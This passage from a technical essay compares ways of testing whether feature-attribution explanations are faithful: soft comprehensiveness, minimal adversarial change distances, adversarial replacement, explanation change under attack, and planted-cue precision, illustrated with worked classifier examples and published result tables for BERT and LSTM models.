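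The soft scores still favour fragile models. With exact explanations, soft comprehensiveness is 0.60 for classifier A and 0.89 for classifier B, which differs only in its higher threshold. Diagnosticity can't detect this bias because it only compares explanations of the same prediction by the same model. For both A and B, ordinary comprehensiveness ranks "superb" above a randomly chosen word whenever the two differ, so its diagnosticity is identical on the two classifiers even though B's score is three times as high. A metric that is excellent at comparing explanations can therefore still be misleading when used to compare models.

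*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) improves on random explanations but still has this limitation. It edits one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" to the same question, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful to the other copy.

Researchers still use the soft scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, reports them alongside the ordinary versions, and *Noiser* (2025) adds the two together to assess explanations of large language models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports scores relative to a random baseline, so that values above 1 are better than chance. Such a baseline is useful when comparing models. Dividing the ordinary comprehensiveness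 of "superb" by the average for a random word gives 2.1 for A and 1.7 for B, which removes B's advantage but doesn't make the two classifiers' scores equal.

### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Deleting part of an input means replacing it with some value that represents "missing", and the choice of value can bias the result. If an evaluator deletes pixels by turning them black, deleting a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the pixel is always scored as unimportant. Yet the black area beside a handwritten "1" may be essential, because filling part of it with white would turn the digit into a "7".

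Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid choosing such a value. They look for the smallest adversarial change, confined to a chosen set of features $S$, that alters the prediction:

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \;\text{ and }\; \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

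The size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an explanation has found the important features, a small change to them should be enough to alter the prediction, so a lower $\epsilon$ is better. When only the remaining features are changed, a higher $\epsilon$ is better because altering the prediction should take a larger change. Computing $\epsilon$ exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues use a gradient-based attack, which finds a change that alters the prediction but may not be the smallest. They repeat the search for important sets of different sizes and take the area under the curve of $\epsilon$ against set size.

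The table shows some of their results for an ImageNet classifier. Their own method, Greedy-AS, searches for explanations that do well on the new test.

| Explanation | Change to important features (lower is better) | Change to the rest (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 45.5 | 27.1 | 276.8 |
| SHAP | 60.0 | 18.3 | 143.3 |
| Random | 56.1 | 18.0 | 314.8 |
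| Greedy-AS | 44.0 | 31.6 | 219.5 |

SHAP had the best deletion area of the methods tested, but did slightly worse than random when the change was confined to important features. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its deletion score came from pixels that disturb the network without meaning anything to a person. They tested only one model on each of three datasets, so they did not examine whether the distances are comparable across models.

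### Comparing distances between models

These distances can't be compared between models if one is more fragile than another. In a linear classifier, the smallest change that alters the label is the margin above the threshold divided by the size of the weights involved. Classifier A's total exceeds its threshold by 3.5 and "superb" has a weight of 2, so the smallest such change to "superb" is 3.5 / 2 = 1.75. The other three weights have a combined size of √3, so the smallest change spread over those words is 3.5 / √3 = 2.02. Classifier C has the same margin as A but double the weights, so both distances are half as large.

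| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above the threshold | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Smallest change to "superb" (lower is better) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Smallest change to the other words (higher is better) | 2.02 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Second distance divided by the first | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

All three explanations are exact, but the first distance makes B and C look more faithful than A, and the second makes them look less faithful. Even a bad explanation of B, which picks out "clever" instead of "superb", needs a change of only 1.5, so it scores better than the best single-word explanation of A. *Don't Lie to Me!* (2022) identifies the general limit behind this: the first distance can never fall below the smallest adversarial change to the whole input, which is a property of the model and not of the explanation.

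The ratio of the two distances is the same for all three classifiers, because uniform fragility shrinks both distances by the same factor. It still distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, since an explanation that picks out "clever" lowers it to 0.41. Hsieh and colleagues do not propose this ratio. It is only a suggestion here and needs testing on real networks. A higher ratio could come from a better explanation or from a classifier that concentrates its weight on one word. If a classifier gave "superb" a weight of 3.5 and each other word 0.5, the ratio would be 4.0 whatever the threshold. The ratio could also mislead if the attack came closer to the true minimum distance on one model than on another.

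Experiments on text confirm that raw distances vary greatly between models. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied the test to BERT and to a BiLSTM, an older type of network, by changing the vectors of the important words. The table shows the distance for random explanations, the distance for the best method, and the second divided by the first.

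| Dataset | BERT, random | BERT, best | BERT, ratio | BiLSTM, random | BiLSTM, best | BiLSTM, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.853 | 0.542 | 0.64 | 5.394 | 3.420 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 1.641 | 1.022 | 0.62 | 14.242 | 8.943 | 0.63 |
| AG News | 1.790 | 0.995 | 0.56 | 13.712 | 9.740 | 0.71 |

Random explanations of BERT look far more faithful than the best explanations of the BiLSTM when measured by raw distance. Some of this gap may come from differences in the scale of the models' word vectors rather than from fragility. Dividing by the distance for random explanations removes the difference in scale, and the two models then look almost identical on SST-2 and Yelp.

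Yin and colleagues also found that the test and comprehensiveness can rank methods differently. On Yelp, integrated gradients had the BiLSTM's best comprehensiveness, at 0.780, but a distance of 12.394, not far below random. The method with the best distance, which uses the same kind of attack as the test, had a comprehensiveness of only 0.166. One reason is that the two tests treat evidence against the predicted label differently. In a review that the model labels positive, deleting "hate" hardly affects the prediction, but making "hate" slightly more negative may reverse it.

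Small adversarial changes to word vectors disturb the input less than deleting words does. In a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, about 80 per cent of the output stayed the same after important words were deleted, compared with 95 per cent after small changes. However, the altered vectors usually match no real word, so they are also unfamiliar inputs.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

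Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, combine adversarial changes with the usual deletion curve. They create an adversarial copy of each image, sound or brain recording, then replace features of the original with those of the copy, most important first. They choose the strength of the attack so that replacing everything reduces the model's accuracy to about chance, and divide the scores by that total drop. A fragile model therefore gets a weaker attack, which should remove part of its advantage. But, as with normalized comprehensiveness, the division does not correct for how soon the drop happens.

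The method checks for bias mainly by ranking features at random. It compares accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked features with accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked ones, and treats a gap as a sign of bias. Both sets are random and equally large, so the expected gap is zero whatever replacement values the evaluator uses. A gap therefore mostly reflects chance variation and is weak evidence of whether the model is fragile. It would be more informative to compare how different models' accuracy changes as features are replaced in random order.

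### Explanations before and after an attack

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, examine whether an explanation changes when an attack fools the model. They reason that if two similar texts get different labels, the model must have processed them differently, and a faithful explanation should show this. They attack texts by swapping synonyms, altering characters, or changing details such as names and numbers, and keep the attacked texts that the model mislabels with at least 70 per cent confidence. They then compare the two word rankings:

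$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rank correlation adapted for texts with different tokens. The distance $d$ is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. Manna and Sett treat a higher $d$ as better. The table shows their results for BERT on SST-2.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Distance, synonyms | Distance, characters |
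|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Plain gradients | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

LIME and SHAP did well on every test. Plain gradients beat gradient times input on both deletion scores but had by far the lowest distance, and Manna and Sett conclude that they are not sensitive enough to attacks. They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that it can expose an unfaithful method but cannot prove a method faithful.

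Even that may be too strong. Random explanations would average about 0.5, well above plain gradients, so a high distance is easy to get without any information about the model. A signed method can also get a high distance just because the label changed. If a review's label changes from positive to negative, every word that supported the old label now counts against the new one, so the ranking reverses even for words that the attack didn't change. Plain gradients usually measure only the size of a word's influence, so their ranking need not reverse. The AG News results fit this explanation. AG News has four topics instead of two labels, so evidence against the old topic is not necessarily evidence for the new one, and the distances fell for every method except plain gradients.

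The study also gives reason for caution about comprehensiveness, which can be high even when the model is inaccurate. LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.86 on a set of tweets in which BERT detected hate speech with only 54 per cent accuracy. That was higher than on SST-2, where BERT was 92 per cent accurate.

### Planting a known cue

All the tests so far infer the quality of an explanation from how the model or the explanation responds to a change. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead arrange for the right explanation to be known:

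1. They invent tokens that appear nowhere in the dataset and choose a rule linking them to the label.
2. They copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. This makes the training set 20 per cent larger.
3. They train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. They test both on new texts that contain the tokens. The first model should be right almost every time and the second only half the time, which shows that the first has learned the rule and that nothing else in the texts reveals the label.
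5. They explain the first model's predictions and measure precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that are planted ones.

The rules took three forms: a single token determined the label, a token counted only when another was present, or the order of two tokens mattered. For the last two, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not rely on one token alone. Models trained on planted data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on the new texts, while models trained without them scored 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one point.

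The table shows precision on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, which is similar to Yin and colleagues' BiLSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Explanation | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
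| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Plain gradients, the worst method in Manna and Sett's test of BERT, were almost perfect here, while gradient times input often missed the planted tokens. This is good reason to doubt that a high distance after an attack indicates faithfulness. The results also show that how easy a model is to explain depends on the method. Gradient times input works much better on the LSTM than on BERT, while plain gradients work better on BERT for the two-token rules.

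Known cues can also help evaluators choose how to remove words. For BERT on the context rule, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to handle the unknown-word token during fine-tuning, but not the mask token.

### Using planted cues to compare models

A model doesn't get a higher precision score just because its answer changes easily. Classifiers A and B would get the same score, because an exact explanation ranks "superb" first for both. Researchers could therefore plant the same cue in the data for ordinary and adversarial training, check that both models learned it, and compare precision along with deletion scores. If adversarial training raised comprehensiveness but left precision unchanged, better explanations would be an unlikely cause. If it raised both,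 the attribution method would have become more accurate, at least for that cue. Bastings and colleagues compared types of network, not training methods, so they did not run this experiment. Fragility could still affect precision indirectly, since methods such as LIME depend on the model's answers to altered texts.

The results may not carry over to ordinary data, because a planted token determines the label completely, whereas the evidence in a real review is usually weaker and spread over several words. A method that does well on a simple cue can also do poorly on a slightly harder one. On long film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on the LSTM for the single-token rule, but 0.35 for the context rule. Each result also comes from a single training run.

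The supposed right answer isn't always certain either. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) warns that a model may not learn every feature that researchers plant. When the planted feature is a single token, near-perfect accuracy largely rules this out. When it is two tokens, near-perfect accuracy shows that the model uses the rule, but not that both tokens influence each prediction equally. A precision of about 0.5 could then mean that the explanation missed a token the model used, or that the model relied mostly on the token the explanation found.

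Adversarial training is another problem for invented tokens. An attack like A2T replaces words with near-synonyms. An invented token has none, so training against such attacks might change how the model treats ordinary words but not how it treats the cue. Bastings and colleagues note that existing words can serve as cues if no training text contradicts the rule. Planting a word that has synonyms would make the test more relevant to this kind of training.
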